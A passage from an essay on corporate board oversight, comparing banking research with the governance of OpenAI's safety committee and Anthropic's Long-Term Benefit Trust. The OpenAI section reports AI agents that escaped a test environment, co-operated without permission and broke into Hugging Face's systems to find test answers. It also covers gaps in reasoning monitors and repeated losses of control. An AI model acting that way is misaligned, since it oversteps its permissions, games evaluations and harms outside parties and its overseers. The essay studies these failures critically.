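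The wider evidence mostly points the same way. In *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, Hau, Radach and Thum (2024) reviewed later studies from Europe, America, Asia and Africa, and reported that the vast majority found a significant link between directors' competence and banks' performance. They argue that the link is probably causal, because it is hard to see why successful banks would pay for competent boards that achieved nothing. Another possible explanation is that good managers run successful banks and also like to have able people on their boards. Many of the studies also measure profits, which can be high for years at a bank taking too much risk.

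Since 2009, German law has required a bank's supervisory board, as a whole, to have the knowledge and experience to monitor the bank. When Hau and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023 for the 17 banks that remained, scores had risen only slightly, and the state banks still lagged behind. The regulator has rejected very few candidates since 2010. A legal duty to appoint competent directors evidently achieves little if the law defines competence loosely and is rarely enforced.

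### When experts favoured more risk

In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and did worse during it.

An earlier draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), covers between 193 and 322 institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, each with more than $1 billion in assets. Minton and colleagues counted independent directors as financial experts if they had worked for a financial institution, held a finance job elsewhere, taught a subject such as economics or accounting, or invested professionally. By this test, about a quarter of independent directors were experts, and about a quarter of the institutions had no experts among their independent directors.

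Banks with more experts on their boards had more volatile share prices and, among the larger banks, less equity to absorb losses. Their shares did better than others' in 2006. In 2007 and 2008, when the average share in the sample lost 40%, a rise of one standard deviation in expertise went with returns about 5% lower. In the full sample, this last result disappeared once the analysis controlled for other factors, such as how much each bank had lent against property, but it remained for the larger half of the banks.

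According to the paper, banks that already had a taste for risk may have recruited financial experts, and those banks might have done even worse without them. The findings are still serious evidence against the view that more experts always make a board more careful.

*Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) found a similar result in Germany. At 200 regional cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009, more financial expertise on the supervisory board was associated with more risk and no better performance.

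### How both findings can be true

Minton and colleagues also compared American boards that had at least one expert with boards that had none, and their results were similar. This is evidence against the idea that the first expert on a board makes it safer and later ones make it bolder. That idea might have explained the results for the German state banks, which had hardly any finance experience and so had the most to gain.

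A more convincing explanation is that expertise helps directors pursue the goals they already have. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2011) suggest that financial experts with a duty to shareholders favour risk because they understand how shareholders benefit from it. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of equity and can make a bet with a 90% chance of gaining $5 billion and a 10% chance of losing $100 billion. Shareholders can lose only their $10 billion, so on average the bet earns them $3.5 billion (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10). Depositors and taxpayers bear the remaining losses, so for all three groups combined the bet loses $5.5 billion on average (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100). An expert loyal to shareholders might approve the bet, while a director who didn't understand it might refuse it out of caution.

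At the German state banks, by contrast, directors failed to stop managers from taking risks that earned poor returns even in ordinary years, if Hau and Thum are right. They were not knowingly accepting risk for a good return. More expertise could easily reduce that kind of mistake while increasing the deliberate risk-taking seen at the American banks. Shareholders' incentives cannot explain everything, though, because customers own the cooperative banks that Froneberg and colleagues studied. Those researchers blame overconfidence among entrepreneurs on the boards. Minton and colleagues also suggest that experts may be more willing to approve complex investments simply because they are familiar with them.

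Researchers also define expertise differently. Minton and colleagues included accountants and professors, and only 12% of their experts were commercial bankers. The former accountant who chaired Silicon Valley Bank would probably count as an expert by their definition, although supervisors found that nobody on the bank's board had experience managing risk at a large bank. Fernandes and Fich, who also studied American banks in the same crisis, measured expertise by years of banking experience. Minton and colleagues describe Fernandes and Fich's results as very different from their own and think the difference in definitions is part of the reason.

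Experts can also bring the habits or interests of their profession to a board. Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2006), in *Financial Expertise of Directors*, studied bankers on the boards of companies outside finance. When commercial bankers joined, the companies raised more outside funding, but most of it went to those that were safe to lend to because they had good credit, but had poor investment opportunities. Investment bankers on the board were associated with larger bond issues and worse acquisitions.

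Expertise looks more useful when it closely matches the problem. Agrawal and Chadha, cited by Minton and colleagues, found that companies with more financial expertise on their boards had to correct their published accounts less often. Papakonstantinou, cited by Hau and Thum, found that companies whose directors had experience in the company's own industry tended to have better share returns and manipulate their earnings less.

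Research on financiers is only a rough guide to how engineers or safety specialists would behave on a board. Financiers take risks for a living, whereas process safety specialists spend their careers preventing accidents and have less reason to become comfortable with danger. A machine-learning researcher on an AI lab's board might resemble either. They may see hazards that others miss, but they may also be so used to the technology that its risks seem ordinary.

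### Outsiders forced onto boards

The strongest causal evidence comes from a change in American law. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to have audit committees made up entirely of independent directors. New stock exchange rules also required most of the board to be independent. Many companies already complied, but others had to add outsiders.

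*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) used this difference to estimate how outside directors affect a company's performance. It found that performance improved when outsiders joined a company that was easy to learn about, and worsened when they joined one that was hard to learn about.

Their 2007 draft, also titled *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, explains that they measured this by how many stock market analysts followed a company, how far the analysts' earnings forecasts missed, and how much the analysts disagreed. Few analysts, large errors and wide disagreement suggested that outsiders would struggle to understand the company. The sample covered 2,897 companies between 1996 and 2005, and 36% of them did not meet the new standards in 2000.

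In the draft, an increase of one standard deviation in the share of outsiders raised the yearly return on assets by 1.6 percentage points at companies that were easy to understand and lowered it by 2.2 points at those that were hard to understand. Q rose by 11% in the first group and fell by 17.8% in the second. These effects cancelled out, so the average was about zero. This may be why many earlier researchers, including Adams and Mehran, found no link between independence and performance.

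The method is imperfect because companies that had few outsiders in 2000 probably differed in other ways from those that had many, and because the same law imposed other duties that may have burdened companies with complicated accounts the most. Still, these companies did not choose when to change their boards, so the evidence is much better than an ordinary comparison. It suggests that a company can make its board formally more independent and end up with worse decisions if the new directors have no practical way to learn about the business.

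### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

Information can also be hard to get because the person who has it does not want to share it. Adams and Ferreira (2005; final version 2007) built a mathematical model of this problem, in which a board both advises and monitors the chief executive. A chief executive who reveals more gets better advice, but also gives the directors more reason to intervene. An independent board monitors more closely, so the chief executive may tell it less.

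In a simplified example, a chief executive has a favourite project with a flaw that only she knows about. If she tells the directors, their advice is worth 10 points each to her and the company. But they may then cancel the project, in which case she would lose 40 points and the company would save 60. If she keeps quiet, the directors give no useful advice and let the project go ahead.

| Board | Chance that it cancels once informed | Chief executive's gain from telling | Company's gain |
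|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 10% | 10 − 4 = 6, so she tells | 10 + 6 = 16 |
| Fairly strict | 20% | 10 − 8 = 2, so she tells | 10 + 12 = 22 |
| Strict | 50% | 10 − 20 = −10, so she keeps quiet | 0 |
| Strict, with auditors who report the flaw | 50% | Her silence no longer matters | 10 + 30 = 40 |

The chief executive shares information with the board as long as the chance of cancellation is below 25%. Up to that point, a stricter board is better for the company. Above it, she stops sharing information, and the company would be better off with a friendlier board. Adams and Ferreira use this reasoning to argue that shareholders sometimes benefit from directors who are on good terms with management.

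The last row drops the assumption that directors learn only from the chief executive. If internal auditors report the flaw, the strict board is the best of the four by a wide margin. The model is therefore a good argument for an information channel that the chief executive does not control, but not for friendly boards at a dangerous company.

Directors can also discourage silence by threatening to dismiss a chief executive who hides a flaw. Suppose they would discover the flaw 30% of the time, and dismissal would leave her 60 points worse off. She would then lose 18 points on average by keeping quiet but only 10 by telling the strict board, so she tells. This works only if the directors can carry out the threat. A chief executive has less to fear from a board like OpenAI's in 2023, which dismissed Altman but could not make the decision last.

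The model fits what Duchin and colleagues found but does not prove that chief executives were hiding things. Outsiders might do badly at companies that are hard to understand even if managers answer every question honestly. Internal auditors would help a good deal if managers were dishonest, but directors would still need time and training to follow a difficult subject.

### Strong risk functions

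The separate risk function is one of the main channels of this kind at a bank. Ellul and Yerramilli scored more than 70 large American bank holding companies on how strong and independent their risk management was, using facts such as the chief risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Minton and colleagues note that the banks with the highest scores just before the crisis did better during it.

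Simply having a chief risk officer seems to matter less. Minton and colleagues found no link between the volatility of a bank's shares and whether it had such an officer or a separate risk committee. Banks with a chief risk officer had better returns in the crisis, but the difference was significant in only two of six tests. Most large banks had a chief risk officer by then, but many of these officers had too little access to the chief executive and the board to influence them. Banks did better in the crisis when the officer reported directly to the board rather than to the chief executive.

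*Risk governance* examines American bank holding companies after regulators raised their standards. Banks whose boards began formally setting how much risk the bank could take performed better afterwards. But Silicon Valley Bank also had such limits, and its managers broke them for years.

The problem of choice also affects these findings. A cautious chief executive is more likely to avoid bad loans, and also more likely to pay a risk officer well and let that officer talk to directors. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to the risk function may therefore come from the chief executive. A board that creates a risk department to restrain a reckless chief executive may then benefit much less than these findings suggest.

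### Value and losses are poor measures of safety

A company's share price reflects what investors expect to gain or lose, and it leaves out most of the harm to other people. The bank's shares in the earlier example should rise when the board approves the bet, so a researcher who used Q to judge that board would call it a good one. Such studies can still show whether directors understand a business or make sensible decisions about money, but they may count choices that a public mission is supposed to prevent as signs of a good board.

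Bank losses are closer to what the public cares about, since taxpayers paid for several of the German rescues. But the studies of expertise mostly examine the same crisis, so they are not really independent tests. Experience with mortgage securities gave a board an advantage in 2008 but might have been much less useful in 2023, when rising interest rates brought down Silicon Valley Bank.

Outside banking, the most serious accidents are too rare for this kind of research. Suppose a study follows 500 companies with a safety expert on the board and 500 without for 20 years. Each company without an expert has a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe every year, and an expert halves that chance. On average, there would be one catastrophe in the group without experts and half of one in the group with them. But there is about a 53% chance that the companies with experts would have at least as many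 catastrophes as the others.

Smaller failures happen often enough that researchers could compare boards by leading indicators such as failed safety tests and overdue repairs. The comparison would be fair only if outsiders checked managers' figures in the same way at every company.

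## OpenAI's safety committee since 2025

Since October 2025, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has made the final decision on whether OpenAI's models are safe enough to release. It is a small committee of part-time directors from the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, and outside directors struggle to understand companies like OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems. Some OpenAI staff had noticed warning signs eight weeks earlier, but there is no public evidence that the committee had heard about them.

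### The agreement with two states

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which could raise money from investors more easily. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the new company's stock, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have opposed the change but agreed not to in return for conditions. California's conditions are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on October 27.

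Under the agreement, a special class of shares gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create new shares that vote on directors. The Foundation has this control only while it keeps the special shares. Its board can give them up, but it must notify California 21 days before agreeing to a change of control.

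Directors of a public benefit corporation normally weigh its mission against shareholders' returns, but on "safety and security issues" the company's directors must consider only the mission. On paper, this rule is much stricter than the law requires. However, the memorandum does not define a safety and security issue. Engineers might see restarting a test after a fault as a scheduling decision, while a director might see it as a safety decision. If nobody recognises it as a safety decision, the rule has no effect.

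The SSC oversees safety and security in developing and releasing models. Under the memorandum, the committee is to have an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, through a separate contract. It can require safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Directors can therefore act on a serious doubt before anyone has proved the danger. Tokyo Electric's managers failed to do this with the tsunami estimate.

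The committee's chair may not serve as a director of the company but can observe all of its board and committee meetings, and receives whatever safety information its board receives. This right to information is valuable, but it covers only what managers have already shared with the company's directors, so it would not give the chair a warning that never went beyond a team of researchers.

In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee. Whether it has played that role depends on who its members are, how much time they have and what managers tell them.

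### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, with Bret Taylor as chair and Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman among its members. Five senior employees also sat on it, so managers were helping to review their own work. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, joined in June. That September Altman left and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, while D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed.

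Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem. He also did foundational work on training models with human feedback, now a standard method. If the three earlier members remain, the committee has expertise in machine learning, alignment, cybersecurity, law and running a technology company. That expertise fits OpenAI's risks far better than the expertise of BP's or Silicon Valley Bank's directors fit theirs. The clearest gap is process safety, since none of the five members has spent a career preventing rare accidents in complex operations.

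The committee is weaker on independence. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose, listed ten directors of the Foundation before Christiano joined. All but Kolter also sat on the company's board. Christiano became the eleventh director but is only a non-voting observer at the company, so nine of the eleven now serve on both boards.

This overlap weakens the Foundation's strongest power, which is to replace the company's board, because most of its directors would be voting to remove themselves. If they decide by simple majority, at least four of the six votes needed would have to come from people who sit on that board. One advantage of the overlap is that directors on both boards see the company's papers, whereas a charity with an entirely separate board might know much less about the business.

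Several directors also have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten, including Taylor, whose company Sierra builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo runs Quora, a major customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, lead two other customers, Nubank and BNY. The *OpenAI Report Card*, compiled by other critics of the company, adds that D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman own shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring.

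None of this shows that a director has put business ahead of safety. A bank that uses ChatGPT gains little from a reckless release, but a stake in a supplier that profits when OpenAI grows faster is a more serious conflict for a director who may have to slow OpenAI down. The agreement leaves the company's board to decide which of its own members count as independent.

### Christiano's appointment

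The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment on September 9, 2026. He remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models, but will recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. These recusals apply only to his government work, so they do not stop him from voting on OpenAI's models as a committee member.

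In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published the day he joined, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. He added that his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

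Christiano has more of the qualities of a good monitor than any outside director had in 2023. He understands the technology, has no seat on the company's board, and has already criticised the company in public. But he has only one vote on the committee, and he joined seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed its most serious known incident.

### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony on May 12, 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said its members had also held up models on many other occasions by asking questions or wanting more data before their final review, and that managers had not pushed back. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial, also reported the formal delays.

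Kolter had an interest in showing that OpenAI's oversight worked, but he was under oath, and many people at the company could have contradicted him. The committee has made a fast-moving company wait, which is more than the evidence shows most of the older boards did. Boeing's directors, for example, received dozens of reports about faulty work but never made faster production conditional on fixing it.

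The informal delays may be the more useful habit. A director can ask for another set of test results without accusing anyone or winning a vote, and managers learn to have the results ready next time. Directors can also use such delays repeatedly, whereas the 2023 board's only strong power was to fire the chief executive, which it could hardly use more than once.

But Kolter did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted or why they happened. A two-day wait for a document would be much less significant than a two-month delay to build a safeguard. It is also unclear whether either formal request came after the new agreement took effect in October 2025. All the delays he described came before a release, when managers needed the committee's approval anyway. A danger that arises while a model is still in training or testing may never come up at a release review.

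### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from an isolated environment during internal tests of their hacking skills. They co-operated without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test answers.

The table draws mainly on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026). The June 27 entry comes from Not For Private Gain, which cites OpenAI.

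| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices unauthorised messages and internet access by an agent |
| June 27 | Staff link suspicious activity to the test but advise that they need not stop it |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident; it makes repairs and resumes testing within days |
| July 10–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly reports the intrusion |
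| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI's staff therefore had about six weeks between the first signs and the attack. The team that saw the signs in May did not make their importance clear to the people handling the July outage, who restarted the tests without understanding that agents had been working together. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as Metz and Stone noted in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. In the summary it published the same day, OpenAI wrote that those signals should have triggered an earlier response.

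Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI credits its own security alert on July 19. California's attorney general later alleged that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In both accounts, OpenAI took about a week to connect its agents to the break-in.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Anthropic later found that its own models had also breached real systems during tests. The OpenAI incident is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's board is worse than its rivals' boards, but better evidence about how warnings were passed on inside the company.

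### When the committee was told

The earliest public sign that the committee knew about the problem is OpenAI's statement of July 21 (OpenAI, 2026), which said the company was "regularly briefing" the committee on new security controls. By July 24 OpenAI had also said that the committee was overseeing its review of the incident, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Neither statement gives the date of the first briefing. In its August account, OpenAI did not say when the directors first heard of the problem, or whether anyone had told them about the signs in May, June or early July.

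The committee's members probably did not know what the agents were doing, and a committee cannot halt something it has not heard about, however strong its powers. If the managers who handled the July outage had not understood the agents' behavior, a part-time committee above them could hardly have done so. Similarly, nobody at BP filed a report on the dangerous kick in the Macondo well six weeks before the blowout.

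The committee's regular meetings would not have helped much either. If it met every seven weeks, like the average large American board, it could have met just before the first signs appeared and not again until after the attack. Directors would have needed a rule like Boeing's, under which managers were supposed to report serious incidents within 24 hours where possible.

Even so, the committee could have found part of the weakness without any warning. OpenAI had publicly disclosed that it used software to check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. This monitoring covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the attack. A director could have asked in the spring which dangerous tests ran without monitoring, much as BP's directors could have asked which rigs did not yet have the new safety system. OpenAI estimated that monitoring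 would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because it is based on the version in use in August, after engineers had studied the incident.

The model mainly responsible was also a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so it would not have come before the committee for approval. The memorandum gives the committee authority over development as well as release, but the committee is only on record as having used it to delay releases. When a lab uses its most capable models internally for months before releasing them, reviews before release come too late to catch some of the worst risks.

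### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI wrote in August that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a warning shot. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident. When the most severe alerts go off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

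These repairs are sensible and directly address the failures of May and July, but OpenAI did not explain in its summary when staff must tell the committee. This matters most for the decision to restart. In July, people under pressure to resume testing approved a restart after fixing the fault they could see. If restarting after a serious breach required the committee's consent, the directors would at least learn of the breach.

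OpenAI also paused training for two weeks on models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios. Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI restarted that run on August 28. In September, OpenAI released Astra, the model it had been preparing, after finding that the model might have a critical level of hacking ability. Decisions like these fall within the committee's remit, but it is unclear whether its members ordered the pause, approved it or only heard about it.

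OpenAI also promised to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out how dangerous a model can be before the company must add safeguards or stop work. The existing version dated from April 2025, although OpenAI had committed to reviewing it at least once a year. The company may have reviewed it and changed nothing. Still, the policy did not mention the committee's power to halt a release and had no safeguards ready for models with critical abilities. Directors don't need to understand machine learning to notice that a policy is overdue.

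### The advocates' case

The most detailed criticism of the committee is Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report. It was written by staff at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, who describe the restructuring as a major loss for the public. They are not neutral, but they cite court transcripts and OpenAI's own documents, and they credit the company where they think it has complied, including on the committee's power to halt releases.

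The critics first argue that part-time directors cannot oversee the company without staff. They found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help with this. Observer reported that the hires the Foundation announced in March 2026 were to lead grant programmes, finance and operations. The Foundation was still looking for an executive director. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The critics think this shows that he does not see oversight as the Foundation's work, but they may be reading too much into it, because he was answering a question about safety research.

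The committee is short of time. If five members each spent 242 hours a year on it, as much as an outside director gives to an entire public-company board, they would supply about 1,200 hours. Lopatto and Field reported that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, which amounts to around 400,000 hours a year. The committee would have one hour for every 330 that the staff spend on the work it is meant to check.

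OpenAI could reply that those 200 people are effectively the committee's staff. The memorandum entitles the Foundation to ask for the company's employees, research and models free of charge. If the two sides disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. This is a generous right, and the *OpenAI Report Card* overstates the agreement by treating a properly staffed committee as a requirement. But the Foundation has to ask, and nothing public shows what it has asked for. Borrowed employees would still depend on the company's managers for their careers, so the committee could not rely on them to report problems with those managers.

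The critics' other main complaint is secrecy. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or the 2024 board resolution that defines its authority, so outsiders do not know which actions need approval or what happens if managers go ahead without it. Not For Private Gain also asks whether the contract will survive OpenAI's planned sale of shares to the public. It is hard to think of a good reason to keep the definition of the committee's powers secret, though OpenAI might have good reasons to keep some security details private.

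OpenAI went further in November 2026 with agreements that give four outside assessors access to some of its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### A letter from three former employees

Directors can also learn about problems from employees who bypass their managers. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent the committee and two other advisory bodies a letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a week after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety staff. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, during the Hugging Face investigation.

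OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that the three employees it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. They replied that they had acted within their jobs and the norms of the time, and that colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside experts. These statements do not establish who is right about the dismissals. A company must be able to protect secrets, and an AI lab has more reason than most to do so.

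The letter matters for oversight either way. Safety researchers are the people most likely to notice a danger early, and they will be slower to report it if they cannot tell what might cost them their jobs. The committee could look into this without taking the former employees' side, by asking for the investigation file and speaking to safety staff with no managers present.

### Two promises due by October 2026

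The agreement gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment met this deadline with about seven weeks to spare. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says the condition requires at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano clearly satisfy it. California's version refers to "one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit), which could in theory mean someone already on the board in 2025. Even the critical *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment complied, though it calls the move the bare minimum and suggests that OpenAI may have timed it for publicity.

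OpenAI has a worse record on its other promise, which requires it to publish a report at least once a year demonstrating progress towards its mission. It does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, more than a month after the first anniversary. The memorandum does not name a date, so OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of the year. But the report is the only document in which the public could expect to read what the committee had done, and Christiano himself asked people to judge the company by what they can verify.

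### California goes to court

California's attorney general already had the legal power to supervise OpenAI's nonprofit, and had investigated its restructuring plans for a year and a half before the deal. The agreement now also requires members of the Foundation's board to be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior managers four times a year. Attorney General Rob Bonta said when he announced the deal in October 2025 that it would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

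On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued the company and the Foundation. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its monitoring. The claims are based on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not on a breach of the 2025 agreement. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab had found, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

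No court has tested these allegations. The most important one for the committee is that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the 80 may have been trivial, but a running count would still have been a good leading indicator for directors, because it would have shown containment failing long before an agent reached another company. Bonta also complains that OpenAI refused to give him details of all the incidents it knew about. If the case goes ahead, his lawyers can ask for the committee's minutes and papers, which should show how many of the 80 incidents its members had heard of, and when.

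## Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can elect four of the company's seven directors. Its trustees, who number up to five, own no shares in Anthropic and do not sit on its board, whereas most directors of the OpenAI Foundation also sit on the board of the company it controls. This gives the trustees more financial independence than OpenAI's directors have. But in October 2026 none of the trustees or outside directors was an AI researcher, and Anthropic's share offering in November gave its founders a controlling vote on most matters outside the trust's power.

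### The case for trustees with no stake

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the founders thought that form too weak on its own, because directors would still have answered only to stockholders. Anthropic argued that this works well enough when customers, workers, suppliers and others affected by a company can bargain with it. The public cannot bargain over a model that endangers national security or upends the economy. It therefore makes less sense for directors to answer only to stockholders when a company could do great harm to outsiders.

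The founders therefore created a stockholder that does not profit. When the economist Ben Bernanke became a trustee, Anthropic explained that trustees hold no equity and that it pays them only for their time and service. They leave everyday decisions to managers and directors. Anthropic's example of their purpose was to make sure its leaders have a reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks and do not put being first to market above everything else.

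The argument is sound as far as incentives go. A bank's shareholders can gain from a bet that loses money overall, and trustees who gain nothing have no such reason to favour it. But someone still has to hear about a bad bet in time and recognise that it is bad. The trustees also act only through the directors they elect, who may not be as disinterested.

### Who controls what after the share offering

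Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, divides ownership and votes among five classes of shares. Financial Express and thezvi, the blog of the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, both describe these classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the vote on general matters |
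| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, from a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of directors |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon, and a charitable fund | No general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters |

The founders' 50.1% of the vote stays the same however many new shares Anthropic sells. Each founder still at the company gets one vote on how to cast it, so any four of the seven can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they cannot agree, their 50.1% is cast in proportion to everyone else's votes. Deadlock will become more likely once one founder leaves, since six people can split evenly.

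The founders can choose the three directors the trust does not elect, and can outvote all other shareholders on general matters. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports Anthropic's statement that no public company has had quite this structure before.

The founders did not have this power when Anthropic began preparing to sell shares. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the prospectus and finds that the first had no founders' share and left control with the trust. A later draft added the share, with no expiry date.

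There is a reasonable case for the founders' share. Once anyone can buy a company's shares, a large fund can collect votes and press for faster growth, and the founders' share makes that nearly impossible. But the founders are executives with a great deal of money at stake. Each had more than 240 million Class A shares in September, counting some options. Those would be worth about $20 billion at the $83 offering price that the Associated Press reported. The share offering thus strengthened a group that is much less impartial than the trustees.

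When enough founders have left, their special share and the employees' votes will disappear, and the trust will become the strongest power in the company. The board will also split into three groups serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, so an outsider could replace only about a third of the directors in any one year. Mowshowitz expects these changes to come well after Anthropic thinks AI will transform the world, in which case the trust will be strongest after the decisions it exists to influence have been made.

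### How others can overrule the trust

As Anthropic's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped draft the rules for changing the trust, which they described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees could change the trust together with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change it without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow over time.

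The lawyers called this last route a failsafe. It protects investors from trustees who behave foolishly, but it also lets investors remove trustees who make the right decision at an inconvenient time. The trust's protection depends on how large a majority is required and who can vote.

For a long time, outsiders could not check the rules for overriding the trust. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found nothing in the company charter that allowed the trust to be overridden, and inferred that the rules must be in the trust agreement. That agreement was still unpublished on October 7, a month before the company expected to sell shares. An earlier essay, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked.

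Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. The employees' votes come almost entirely from shares they have pledged to charity, so those who give more have more say. If he is right, the people who can overrule the trustees include the chief executive, whom the trust's directors oversee. Employees don't profit from pledged shares, which is some comfort, but they may still side with a chief executive they like. OpenAI's staff defeated its board in 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's staff would have a formal vote as well as that threat.

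Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, reports that Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School consider the failsafe the arrangement's best feature. They compare the arrangement with the one at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors, who chose their own successors, protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed and Unilever lost billions in market value, so in 2022 it gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell there, which the directors had been trying to prevent.

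Fried thinks that trustees who know investors can remove them will back down before that happens. This is plausible, and OpenAI's experience in 2023 supports it. But Fried and Reiter's evidence comes from only three companies, and a trust that always backs down gives the public very little protection. They also wrote before the founders' share was publicly known. Fried imagined investors restraining the trust, whereas Mowshowitz thinks much of that power lies with the company's own leaders and staff.

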